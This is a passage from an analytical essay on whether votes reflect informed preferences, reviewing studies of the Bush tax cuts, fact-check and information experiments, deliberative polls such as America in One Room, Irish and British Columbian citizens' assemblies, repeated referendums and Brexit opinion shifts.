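A dispute about President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts shows how much results depend on whether the regression lets knowledge affect groups differently. In his 2005 article *Homer Gets a Tax Cut*, Bartels used a 2002 national survey in which two-thirds of those with an opinion supported the cuts. Better-informed people were less likely to support them, after he controlled for party and income. He concluded that the plurality in favour was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance".

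Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2005), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, reanalysed the same survey. Bartels had used a single coefficient for the effect of information on everyone, so they ran separate regressions for liberals and conservatives, and for Democrats and Republicans. The percentages who supported the cuts, grouped by how well informed interviewers thought they were, already show the difference:

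| | Average or lower | Fairly high | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| Liberals | 51% | 41% | 37% |
| Conservatives | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Democrats | 54% | 39% | 35% |
| Republicans | 89% | 91% | 96% |

In the regressions, the coefficient on information was strongly negative for liberals (−2.23) and Democrats (−1.57). For conservatives (0.39) and Republicans (0.10), it was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Bartels's single figure of −0.91 came mainly from the large differences among people on the left.

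We can use the figures in the table for a rough version of the informed-electorate method. If every liberal had supported the cuts as often as the best-informed liberals, and every conservative as often as the best-informed conservatives, their combined support would have stayed at about 69%. If we group people by party instead, it falls from 69% to 67%. This estimate leaves out income and other traits, but it suggests that ignorance was far from the whole explanation for majority support for the cuts, and that more information would have pushed liberals and conservatives further apart.

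Lupia and colleagues also point out that Bartels didn't analyse any questions about the tax cuts that had right or wrong answers. He had noticed that many people supported the cuts while saying that growing inequality was bad, and they seemed confused to him. But these people might have wanted a quick boost to the economy more than they wanted less inequality, or they might have preferred a more equal tax cut if one had been offered. They might also have cared less about inequality than they told the interviewer. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. Well-informed people also disagreed about the policy. Alan Blinder, an economist who had advised President Clinton, thought the first year's tax cut was too small.

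This is a good reply to the claim about ignorance, but it doesn't show that the Republicans' support was free of error. The 96% of the best-informed Republicans who supported the cuts may have understood them and liked them. They may also have heard more Republican arguments than anyone else, including some bad ones, just as the best-informed liberals had heard more arguments from Democrats. We can't tell from an interviewer's rating which of them knew what the tax cuts would do.

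### Telling people where the parties stand

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by choosing at random who receives the information. The two groups will then be alike on average in their interest in politics, their values and everything else.

Fowler and Margolis (2014), in *A more informed electorate would benefit the Democratic Party*, studied the effect of information about the parties' positions. In their surveys, 45% of Americans did not know which party was keener to raise capital gains tax. Among those who did know, 58% thought capital gains should be taxed at the same rate as ordinary income or higher, compared with 77% of those who didn't.

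Without controls, the informed-electorate method predicts that support for the higher tax would fall to 58% if everyone knew where the parties stood. Fowler and Margolis think it more plausible that informed and uninformed people simply have different political views. On their account, people who learned the parties' positions would still want the higher tax, but their opinion of the parties would change because they would discover that the Democrats were more likely to enact it.

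To test this, researchers told some people the parties' positions on abortion, gay marriage, gays in the military, the minimum wage, a tax credit for low earners and unemployment insurance. These people remembered the information, and their attitudes shifted towards the Democrats. The shift was 15% of the scale among those who had known least, about the usual gap between Republicans and independents, while the attitudes of those who were already fully informed didn't shift.

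The choice of issues might have favoured the Democrats. If the list had included crime and immigration, some of the same people might have remembered why they preferred Republicans. But Fowler and Margolis got nearly identical results in another experiment with different issues and a different sample. They measured attitudes to the parties rather than votes, so we don't know how many people would have voted differently.

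Their result seems to conflict with Bartels's estimate that Democrats did slightly better than they would have if voters were fully informed. But he studied earlier elections, and his best-informed voters knew far more than the party positions they told people about. His method also assumes that less-informed people would, if informed, vote like better-informed people with similar backgrounds, so it treats any difference in what the two groups want as an effect of information. If poor people who know little about politics are more left-wing than those who know a lot, his regression could show knowledge moving poor people to the right, while an experiment showed that it helped them find the party on the left.

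The experiments are stronger evidence that votes can misrepresent what people want now than that their wants would change if they grew up. Someone who votes for the wrong party because he doesn't know its position on the minimum wage is like Fred, who asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. The voter could correct his mistake by learning the party's position, without becoming any wiser about wages.

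### Telling people facts about the world

Learning a specific fact can change people's views of a policy. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens told some Americans that crime had fallen for the seventh year in a row, and others that foreign aid made up less than 1% of government spending. The first group became less supportive of spending more on prisons, and the second less supportive of cutting aid. Measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture these effects, so someone could do well on a standard test and still lack the fact that would change their mind.

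Both questions asked whether to spend more or less than at present, and the answer depends on what people think is happening now. Someone who thinks foreign aid takes 20% of the budget and wants it to take 5% will want to cut it. If she learns that it takes less than 1%, she should want to raise it, though her idea of the right amount hasn't changed. Similarly, someone who hears that crime is falling may see less need for new prisons without changing her mind about what criminals deserve. This may be why Gilens found an effect and Landry and Shi, who measured support for harsh punishment, did not.

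Gilens also found that new facts had the most effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, while in Fowler and Margolis's experiment they had the most effect on people who knew least. Well-informed people already knew where the parties stood, so they learned nothing new from Fowler and Margolis's experiment. But many of them didn't know the crime trend or the size of the aid budget, and they were probably better at seeing how those facts bore on the question than people who knew little about politics.

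Correcting a large mistake about immigration had much less effect. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin describe seven survey experiments over 11 years. Non-Hispanic Americans overestimated how much of the population was born abroad. When the researchers gave them the correct figure, they lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

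If people had wanted less immigration because they thought a quarter of the country was foreign-born, they should have been more relaxed about it once they knew the true figure, as the woman in the aid example was. Since they mostly weren't, that belief was probably not their main reason. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin suggest that people may overestimate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration. Landry gives a similar explanation for beliefs about crime.

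Correcting a candidate's claims may have even less effect on support for the candidate. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks of Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020). In one experiment, they showed people a passage from his convention speech that suggested crime was rising, and gave some of them a correction based on FBI figures. In another, they corrected a claim about jobs from a televised debate. The corrections made even Trump supporters' beliefs about crime and jobs more accurate, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of Trump.

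These survey experiments can rule out a large change in whom people support after a fact-check, but not a small one that could decide a close election. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by less than one percentage point each, and an experiment would usually need many thousands of participants to detect a change of that size.

### Why a vote may stay the same

Someone can accept a fact that counts against a candidate and still sensibly vote for them. Suppose a man weighs up taxes, judges, immigration and everything else, and gives Trump 80 points out of 100 and Hillary Clinton 20. If he learns that Trump was wrong about crime and takes off 5 points, he still prefers Trump by 75 to 20. A change that small would switch only people who were nearly undecided. His unchanged vote doesn't show that he didn't care about the truth, or that he would never change his mind however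 much he learned.

His belief about crime may also have had no effect on his vote. Bartels describes a study by Gabriel Lenz of the debate about privatising Social Security, the American public pension system, during the 2000 presidential campaign. By election day, people's views on privatisation closely matched their choice of candidate, but Lenz found little evidence that they had changed their vote because of the issue. Most had learned where their candidate stood and then adopted the same position. If a voter forms his beliefs this way, we could correct them one after another without changing his vote.

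This is awkward for a critic who holds the outgrowing view because they think voters have been misled. If voters learn the truth and still want the same thing, their original vote was better evidence of their informed preference than the critic supposed. The critic can reply that the vote came from party loyalty, which people should also outgrow. That may be right, but giving voters more facts about crime or immigration won't show it. The critic would have to argue that voters themselves would reject their loyalty if they saw how it shaped their beliefs, much as Fred would disown his plan to kill Steve if he saw his own hatred. Some voters would, but others think standing by their party is a good way to vote because they trust it more than their own judgment of each issue.

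The critic has a much stronger case when people want a policy as a means to something else. In Rose and colleagues' experiment, people who read that harsher sentences might not deter crime became much less willing to double them, and Gilens's participants were less eager to cut foreign aid once they knew how little it cost. If a referendum on cutting aid passed with 52% of the vote, and most voters thought aid took a fifth of the budget, we could reasonably doubt that an informed public would have voted the same way. We would have much less reason to doubt the result of a presidential election won with 58%, even if the same voters were just as wrong about aid.

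Most of these experiments gave people one or two facts and asked for their opinions a few minutes later. A voter who learned about crime, prisons, budgets and the parties' records together might change his mind even if no single fact would have changed it. He might also need time to see that some of his views conflict, or to hear from people who would have to live with the policy. But if his vote changed after he heard from other people, the cause could be their arguments, their company or his wish to agree with them, rather than the information he gained.

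## How far deliberation changes political views

Most survey experiments give people little time to think and no chance to hear from those who disagree with them. In deliberative polls, participants have a few days to think and to hear opposing views, which is closer to the conditions Yudkowsky describes, where people know more, think longer and grow up together.

### How a deliberative poll works

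The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, and organisers have now used it about 160 times around the world. A typical poll has five steps:

1. A polling organisation draws a random sample of voters and asks what they think of a list of proposals, before they have seen any material.
2. A committee whose members hold different views checks a written briefing, which gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
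3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups. The organisers assign people to groups at random, and a moderator raises arguments on both sides without giving an opinion.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. The participants answer the original questionnaire again in private. They never vote as a group or try to reach agreement.

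Where possible, a control group answers the same questions at both times without taking part.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, explain why they think the second set of answers shows what the public would think under good conditions. A voter among millions has little reason to study a policy, but someone in a group of 13 can expect others to listen to her and will have to give reasons for her views. The psychologist Ziva Kunda found that people who expect to justify their judgments to others try to be accurate rather than to defend what they already think. Many partisans may also have heard only their own side's arguments, so hearing the other side's arguments presented fairly could move them towards that side.

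A press release about a later poll, Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, goes further and says the method reveals "an authentic will of the people". That is a claim about idealised preferences, and it depends on accepting that the organisers' conditions of balanced arguments, mixed groups and private answers are the right ones. Someone who thinks people see moral questions most clearly among members of their own church would choose different conditions.

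Organisers could save a lot of money by posting the briefing to people and polling them again, without any discussion. But Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier deliberative polls tested this, people who received only the information hardly changed their opinions. They also worry that information alone makes partisans hold their views more firmly. The experiments with deterrence research and with fact-checks of Trump show that neither point always holds. Discussion may matter most on questions where people have taken their party's side without thinking much about the other side.

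### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed a deliberative poll in Dallas called America in One Room. Another 844 people served as controls. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. For each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most of each party's members who took a side agreed with their own extreme. Some of the changes on these proposals were huge:

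| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government bond that matures at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
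| Raise the minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The controls' opinions barely changed. After allowing for those changes, Fishkin and colleagues found that the parties had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, counting one on which both ended up on the same side. On a few others, including a Green New Deal, the parties ended slightly further apart. They moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply. Discussion therefore mostly narrowed the widest partisan gaps, as one would expect if partisans had heard only one side of those arguments.

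People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement is to be expected, because someone at 10 can only stay there or come down. But the controls who started at 10 had the same limit, and the participants still moved significantly more.

On average, the participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left in the other four areas. Caplan reported a similar split in regression estimates of informed opinion. Democrats in Dallas worried that ambitious programmes would add to the national debt, and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different costs. But participants from both parties also became more opposed to cutting the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15%, and opposing such a cut is usually a left-wing position. Greater concern about public finances would explain both changes better than a general move to the right.

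It is less clear what the Republicans learned about immigration. Only registered voters took part, so the sample contained no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. A Republican who had never thought about such people may have learned something important about who the law would affect. Another might show the same change on the questionnaire but decide a month later that one touching story had swayed him too much.

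The participants also came to like the other party more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

### What was left a year later

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants and the controls again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' scores had moved most of the way back, and the lasting effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared these scores with the controls'. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

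In October 2020, just before the presidential election, the participants nevertheless planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 points. Biden's lead among the controls was 3.8 points, close to the national result. It would be strange if a weekend had changed people's votes more lastingly than their opinions, since political scientists usually find that votes are harder to change.

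Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged, which they call a civic awakening. In the later surveys, participants were more likely than controls to follow the campaign closely and to think their own political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They hadn't been more likely to know this at the end of the weekend, so they seem to have learned it on their own afterwards. The differences were largest among people slightly to the left of centre, with scores between 3 and 5, who had been less engaged than people at either end. Fishkin and colleagues think these people began to pay attention, noticed which candidate was closer to their views, and voted for Biden.

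Part of this explanation is well supported. Paying attention to the campaign, knowing more and valuing one's own opinions all helped explain why participants were more likely to vote, but did not significantly explain why they planned to vote for Biden. Only the change in their policy views over the weekend significantly explained that, and it raised the probability of voting for him by about 2 percentage points overall and 6 in the middle group.

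Each person who switches from Trump to Biden adds two votes to Biden's lead, so a 24-point difference in the lead requires roughly 12 switchers in every 100 people. The measured route accounts for about two of them, and higher turnout can't account for the other ten or so. About 91% of participants intended to vote, compared with 86% of controls, and even if all five extra voters in every 100 chose Biden, they would add only five points to his lead.

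One possible explanation is that Trump supporters among the participants stopped answering the surveys. Fishkin and colleagues found no sign of this, because the differences between participants and controls in party, age, education and other traits stayed about the same from one survey to the next. But differences that existed from the start could still have contributed to the 28-point lead. The tables in their first article list 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans among the participants, so some of the lead probably reflects who came to Dallas, unless the controls were as heavily Democratic.

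To allow for such differences, the researchers also built a formula that predicted the controls' 2020 votes from their party, policy views, background and opinions of Trump and Biden in 2019, then applied it to the participants. The formula was about right for most participants, but it underestimated support for Biden mainly among those with scores between 3 and 5, particularly those without a college degree. This makes it more likely that the weekend affected some people's votes, but the raw gap between the groups may exaggerate the effect.

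Participants did not judge Trump's response to the pandemic more harshly than controls with similar policy views, which counts against the pandemic as another possible cause. Nor did they start out much better informed than the controls, or more willing to think that their opponents had good reasons. They could still have differed in ways that nobody measured, since people who agree to spend a weekend discussing tax with strangers are probably unusual.

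Policy views also predicted votes more strongly among participants than among controls. This gap was largest for the views people held in July 2020 and smallest for those they held at the end of the weekend. If that pattern is real, the participants voted more consistently on the opinions they had gone back to, not on those they had formed in Dallas. So a vote can become better evidence of what someone wants even if what they want stays the same.

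### Later polls

In June 2023, more than 500 Americans took part in an online version about voting and elections. About three months later, more of the change had survived than after the Dallas poll. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study gives these figures for the whole sample:

| | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore prisoners' voting rights on release | 50% | 65% | 58% |
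| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% |

On three of the four policies, roughly half of the change lasted. The lab chose to report policies that showed a significant lasting change, so the average for all the proposals may be lower. Three months is also much shorter than ten, and people may hear fewer attacks on ballot audits than on immigration. But participants' confidence in their own opinions hardly faded, which fits the idea that deliberation affects engagement for longer than it affects policy views.

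A poll in July 2024 brought together 430 first-time voters, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024). Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, followed up with them before and after that year's election. She found that some opinion changes persisted, including a greater commitment to bipartisan solutions on energy and the environment. Participants also remained more engaged and more likely to vote. In July 2026, before the midterm elections, the Hoover Institution and its partners held a similar event in Washington for 400 first-time voters.

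A smaller poll in Pennsylvania in June 2025 had 175 participants and 502 controls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* summary for the state reports that support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25% to 50%, and support for defending Taiwan with military aid if China invaded rose from 35% to 69%. Support for free tuition at public colleges fell from 60% to 46% after participants discussed its cost and the help that poorer students already get. Dissatisfaction with American democracy fell from 75% to 54%.

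If Pennsylvania had held a referendum on free tuition that week, the result would have depended on whether people voted before or after the weekend of deliberation. At least 14 of every 60 supporters, nearly a quarter, stopped supporting it. A referendum on term limits for state legislators would have passed either way, since support was 78% both times. Support for work requirements for people on Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, also stayed the same, at 59%. A critic of a vote therefore can't assume that deliberation would have changed its result just because it changed another result by 20 points.

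Some of the larger changes may show people forming an opinion for the first time rather than correcting one. Support for a "Resilient Resource Reserve" to protect American producers from foreign shocks rose from 45% to 72% over the weekend, but few people can have had a settled view of it beforehand, so their first answers were perhaps guesses. A vote based on such a guess would be weak evidence of anything, and it wouldn't show that the voter had an immature preference to outgrow.

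Some of the Pennsylvanians' answers were also in tension with each other. They became much more willing to defend Taiwan, while support for raising defence spending by 5% a year fell from 44% to 29%. They also became more supportive both of keeping areas for single-family homes only and of letting homeowners add a small second dwelling. Both pairs of views can be consistent, since someone may think that the armed forces are already strong enough, or that a small second dwelling doesn't spoil a street of family homes. But a participant who hadn't noticed the tension would still need to think the issues through further after the weekend.

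Deliberative polls in Dallas and Pennsylvania produced different results on similar questions, which makes it harder to treat a single poll as the public's mature view. In Dallas in 2019, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell by 31 points, and Democrats also became more opposed. In Pennsylvania, about 43% of the whole sample supported the same idea both before and after deliberating. Democratic support for a bond for every newborn fell by 41 points in Dallas, but Democratic support for a similar state proposal fell by only 7 points in Pennsylvania. The samples, years and briefings all differed, and with 175 people in the Pennsylvania sample, an overall percentage could easily be off by 7 points by chance. Even so, the results suggest that people's conclusions depend a good deal on when and where they deliberate.

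### From an assembly to a referendum

Ireland provides a rare chance to compare a deliberating group with a whole electorate. Its Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 members of the public and a judge who chaired it, spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on abortion, which the constitution then prohibited in nearly all cases. Unlike a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly has to agree on recommendations, so its members voted by secret ballot. 87% said the existing provision should not stay as it was, and 64% said abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reason. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved replacing the provision with one that let parliament legislate on abortion. The government had already said it would allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

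The assembly's 64% and the referendum's 66.4% are very close, though an assembly of 99 members could easily have been ten points off by chance. The match gives some support to the idea that a small deliberating group can represent a larger public, but it doesn't show that deliberation changed anyone's mind. If most Irish people already wanted abortion to be legal, the assembly and the electorate would have agreed without learning anything. If the months of debate before the referendum did persuade people, the voters had deliberated too. The assembly also helped bring about the referendum and may have influenced the vote, so the two results are not independent.

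An assembly and an electorate don't always agree so well. British Columbia's assembly of about 160 people studied voting systems for most of 2004 and backed a new one by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required, and in a second referendum in 2009 only 39% did. Irish voters had argued about abortion for decades, but few people in British Columbia had spent a year comparing voting systems. On a technical subject, an assembly's vote may be better evidence of informed preferences than a referendum, because its members have learned things that most voters haven't.

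### Groups that became more extreme

Discussion can also move people's political views further apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado. Separate groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. They talked about each issue for around 15 minutes and tried to reach a shared verdict. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

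Politeness can't fully explain the result. The same researchers report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) that people's anonymous opinions also became more extreme, and that members of each group became more alike.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar in the team, calls this *group polarisation* and gives two main causes. If nearly everyone in a room is liberal, most of the arguments they hear will be liberal ones, including some that are new to them. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and don't want to seem less committed. Suppose six people rate a carbon tax at 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, averaging 7.5. If each knows a different argument for the tax, they could reasonably feel more confident after sharing all six, and the average might rise to 8.5. None of them has heard a good argument against the tax, even though everyone has been honest and made no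 error of logic.

Researchers who work with deliberative polls have checked whether their groups' averages also moved towards the nearer end of the scale, as the Colorado groups' did. Across 21 polls with 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, they examined 2,601 cases of a group discussing an issue. The average moved towards the nearer end in only 45% of cases, and on average the groups moved very slightly towards the middle. Members became more alike in about 60% of cases, but only by a tiny amount. Groups also did not usually move towards the opinions their male, richer or better-educated members held at the start.

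On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' views moved by an average of about 2 points in one direction or the other. The researchers conclude that participants were mostly weighing the arguments rather than following the group. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) also reports persuasion in a large randomised experiment.

This is a strong reply to the fear that discussion always makes people more extreme, but weaker evidence that participants moved towards what they would want after full consideration. If a briefing left out the best argument against a policy, it could move all the groups in the same wrong direction without making them more extreme, more alike or more deferential. The researchers assume that there is a view each person would reach with unlimited information and reflection, and that weighing arguments brings people closer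 to it. Anyone who thinks there is no fact about what a person would want if they grew up would reject the first assumption.

The two kinds of event differ in several ways at once:

| | Colorado | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a group | Mostly of similar views | A random mix |
| Arguments | Whatever members brought | A balanced briefing and opposing experts |
| Task | Try to reach a shared verdict | Decide for oneself |
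| Time | Minutes on each issue | Usually a weekend |

We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference matters. In a 2000 article, Sunstein accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise, and attributed this to their distinctive setting, which includes materials that present claims on each issue. The composition of the groups probably matters a great deal too, since a liberal among liberals has nobody to tell her why a conservative disagrees. Having to reach a shared verdict also gives people a reason to give way to an emerging majority.

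Participants in both Boulder's like-minded groups and Dallas's mixed groups could honestly say that they had talked an issue over and reached a clearer view. Boulder's liberals might even say that they had grown up a little together. A defender of the outgrowing view therefore has to explain why discussion in mixed groups counts as maturing and discussion in like-minded groups doesn't. People who want their opinions to survive the best objections have a good reason to prefer mixed groups, because only mixed groups are likely to raise those objections. But a monk who thinks he needs years among other monks to understand his duties may not accept that reason.

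### A weekend and decades of growth

A deliberative poll can show whether an opinion changes when people hear both sides, and in which direction it moves first, but not where it would end up after fifty years. The Democrats who turned against the $15 minimum wage in Dallas might have become more opposed after a second weekend, or heard a convincing reply and changed back.

The return to old opinions is also hard to interpret. Fishkin and colleagues think it doesn't matter for the poll's main purpose, which is to find out what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. This is a fair defence of the poll as advice to a government. A proof is no worse because someone who followed it in a lecture can't repeat it a year later. But this defence isn't enough for the outgrowing view, since people who had outgrown an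 opinion wouldn't normally take it up again within a year.

The participants may also have had good reasons to change back. By July 2020 they had lived through months of a presidential campaign and a pandemic, and had perhaps heard answers to arguments that had impressed them in Dallas. Their views at the end of the weekend are the better guide to their informed preferences if they later forgot what they had learned, but their July views are better if they had learned something more. Inviting the same people back for a second weekend could help show which happened. If their opinions returned to where the first weekend had left them, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

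The defender can also point out that the participants went home to people who had not taken part. Under Yudkowsky's proposal everyone would grow up together, so a Republican who had changed his mind about refugees might find that his brother and neighbours had been thinking about them too. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin once proposed something similar on a smaller scale, a national holiday called Deliberation Day on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups before a presidential election. Opinions might last longer if people's friends had heard the same arguments. They might also last longer because going back to an old opinion is harder once one's friends have given it up, which would make the new opinion more stable but no better supported.

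## How electorates change over years and generations

A deliberative poll can track people's opinions for a weekend, or at most a year or so afterwards. To see what happens over decades, we can look at places that voted twice on nearly the same question.

In 1959, Swiss men refused to let women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they agreed to it. Irish voters put a ban on abortion into their constitution in 1983 and took it out in 2018. Californians banned same-sex marriage in 2008 and removed the ban from the state constitution in 2024. But they had also voted in 1996 to ban affirmative action, meaning preferences by race or sex in public jobs, contracts and university admissions, and in 2020 they voted to keep that ban. The official results below give the share of the vote for the side that won the first time:

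| | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: keep women from voting | 66.9% (1959) | 34.3% (1971) |
| Ireland: ban abortion in the constitution | 66.9% (1983) | 33.6% (2018) |
| California: ban same-sex marriage | 52.2% (2008) | 37.4% (2024) |
| California: ban affirmative action | 54.6% (1996) | 57.2% (2020) |

Some of the people who voted the first time had died by the second vote, and some who voted the second time had been too young to vote the first time, or not yet born. So the results alone don't show that people outgrew three of these votes and held to the fourth.

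### A majority can reverse with no change of mind

Suppose 100 people vote on longer prison sentences, and 60 are in favour. Over the next twenty years, 30 of the voters die, most of them supporters, and 30 young people reach voting age, most of them opponents. The vote is then held again. Everyone eligible votes both times, and nobody changes their mind.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | 60 | 40 |
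| Voters who die | −24 | −6 |
| Voters who come of age | +6 | +24 |
| Second vote | 42 | 58 |

Support for longer sentences has fallen from a comfortable majority to a clear minority, but the 70 people who voted both times still favour them by 36 to 34. Political scientists call the replacement of older voters by younger ones *cohort replacement*.

If the electorate stays the same size and a share *r* of it is replaced, then

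change in support = *r* × (newcomers' support − support among those who died) + (1 − *r*) × (change in support among survivors).

In the example, *r* is 0.3. Support is 20% among the newcomers and was 80% among those who died, so the first part is 0.3 × (20 − 80), or −18 points. The second part is zero. But support could also have fallen from 60 to 42 if nobody had died and 18 supporters had changed sides. We can't tell from the two totals which of these happened.

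### The repeated votes

In Switzerland, replacement can't explain the whole reversal. The number of men who voted no halved, from about 655,000 to 324,000, and far fewer than half of them can have died in twelve years. Turnout fell from 67% to 58%, so some opponents may have stayed at home. But it seems unlikely that support could have risen from a third to two-thirds unless many men changed their minds. They had new evidence, because Vaud, Neuchâtel, Geneva and several other cantons had let women vote in cantonal elections by then.

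Replacement probably explains much more of the change in Ireland, where 35 years passed between the votes. Anyone who voted in 1983 was at least 53 in 2018. In an Ipsos exit poll for *The Irish Times*, about 60% of voters aged 65 and over opposed lifting the ban, while 87% of those under 25 supported it. Everyone in the older group was at least 30 in 1983, when 67% of voters supported the ban, so on balance their views had probably not changed much.

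Some of them did have a reason to reconsider. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar died in a Galway hospital after doctors refused to end her pregnancy during a miscarriage. A voter who had supported the ban in 1983 without expecting such cases might have regretted that vote for much the same reason that Fred regrets asking for box A. But a 30-year-old who voted to lift the ban in 2018 was born after the 1983 vote, so had no earlier vote to regret.

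The Californian votes on marriage are harder to compare because less depended on the second one. Federal courts had stopped the state from enforcing its ban in 2013, and the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, so voters in 2024 were deciding whether to delete words that had no effect. Someone who had voted for the ban might have voted to delete it because the matter was settled, without coming to think it was wrong.

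Between the two votes on affirmative action, non-Hispanic white people fell from about half of California's population to just over a third. The state also became far more Democratic, and Joe Biden won 63% of its vote in the same election in which voters kept the ban. A prediction in 1996 that Californians would soon turn against the ban would have been wrong about the people who were already voting then, those who joined the electorate later, or both.

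### Brexit

Britain has not voted again on leaving the European Union, but pollsters have asked about it often enough to separate the voters who changed their minds from those who died or came of age. Leave won in 2016 with 51.9% of the vote. In an Ipsos poll of likely voters in October 2026, cited in Full Fact's *Brexit* (2026), 63% said they would support rejoining in a referendum and 34% would oppose it.

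The political analyst Peter Kellner (2026), in *Britain’s pro-Brexit majority has literally died out*, estimates how the change came about. His figures, in millions of voters, give the following steps:

| | For membership | Against | Share for membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum in 2016 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 48% |
| Without those who have died | 14.0 | 13.6 | 51% |
| With new voters added | 17.5 | 14.3 | 55% |
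| With changes of mind | 20.0 | 11.8 | 63% |

On these estimates, Britain would now have a majority for membership even if nobody had changed their mind. Deaths and new voters account for about 7 points of the 15-point rise in support, and changes of mind for about 8. Persuasion's *How solid is opinion shift on Brexit and Rejoin?* (2026) similarly attributes about 40% of the fall in support for Leave in England and Wales to changes in who makes up the electorate.

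Nobody knows how the people who have since died voted, so Kellner infers it from their ages. In *The UK and closer ties with the EU* (2025), which gives an earlier version of the estimate, he explains that over-65s backed Leave by 64% to 36%. He also assumes that 60% of the seven million people who have since reached voting age would vote, and that they oppose Brexit by about five to one. Eunews (2026) reports a slightly larger ratio from June polling, in which 70% of those who were too young to vote in 2016 wanted to rejoin and 11% wanted to stay out.

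The table leaves out people who could have voted in 2016 but didn't, and they can matter a lot. What UK Thinks' *The Importance of Non-Voters* (2022) describes a July 2022 poll in which 80% of Leave voters would have voted to stay out and 80% of Remain voters to rejoin. Rejoining was narrowly ahead only because people who hadn't voted in 2016, presumably including many who had been too young, favoured it by nearly four to one.

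We can use the switching model to ask whether the original voters would have reversed their decision. Even if the other 20% on each side in 2022 had all changed sides, which surely overstates the switching, Leave's share would have fallen only from 52% to about 51%, and the same voters would have chosen Leave again. People who said in 2022 that the country regretted Brexit were therefore describing a different group of people from those who had chosen it.

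By 2026 this was no longer true. In YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?*, a survey from June, 23% of Leave voters supported rejoining, while 12% of Remain voters opposed it. At those rates, support for leaving falls from 52% to about 46%. More in Common's *Brexit 10th Anniversary Webinar* (2026) reports that only 18% of Leave voters would rejoin, but that would still reverse the result if 12% of Remain voters switched, because anything above 15% would be enough.

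### Regret and wanting to go back

Some Leave voters seem to have made Fred's kind of mistake. Kellner (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, cites a study by the research organisation NatCen that tracked voters' opinions. In 2017, 57% of Leave voters expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall. By 2024, most Leave voters felt that these hopes had not been met. If someone voted to leave only for those results, his vote was poor evidence of what he wanted.

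But many other Leave voters are disappointed with Brexit and still don't regret their vote. In YouGov's survey, only 25% of Leave voters called Brexit a success, though 64% still thought the country had been right to leave. Of that 64%, only 36% called it a success. They may have wanted Britain to make its own laws whatever happened to the economy, or they may blame the politicians who carried Brexit out. Among Leave voters who thought it had failed, 57% held the EU responsible. More economic data would probably not change their minds about the vote.

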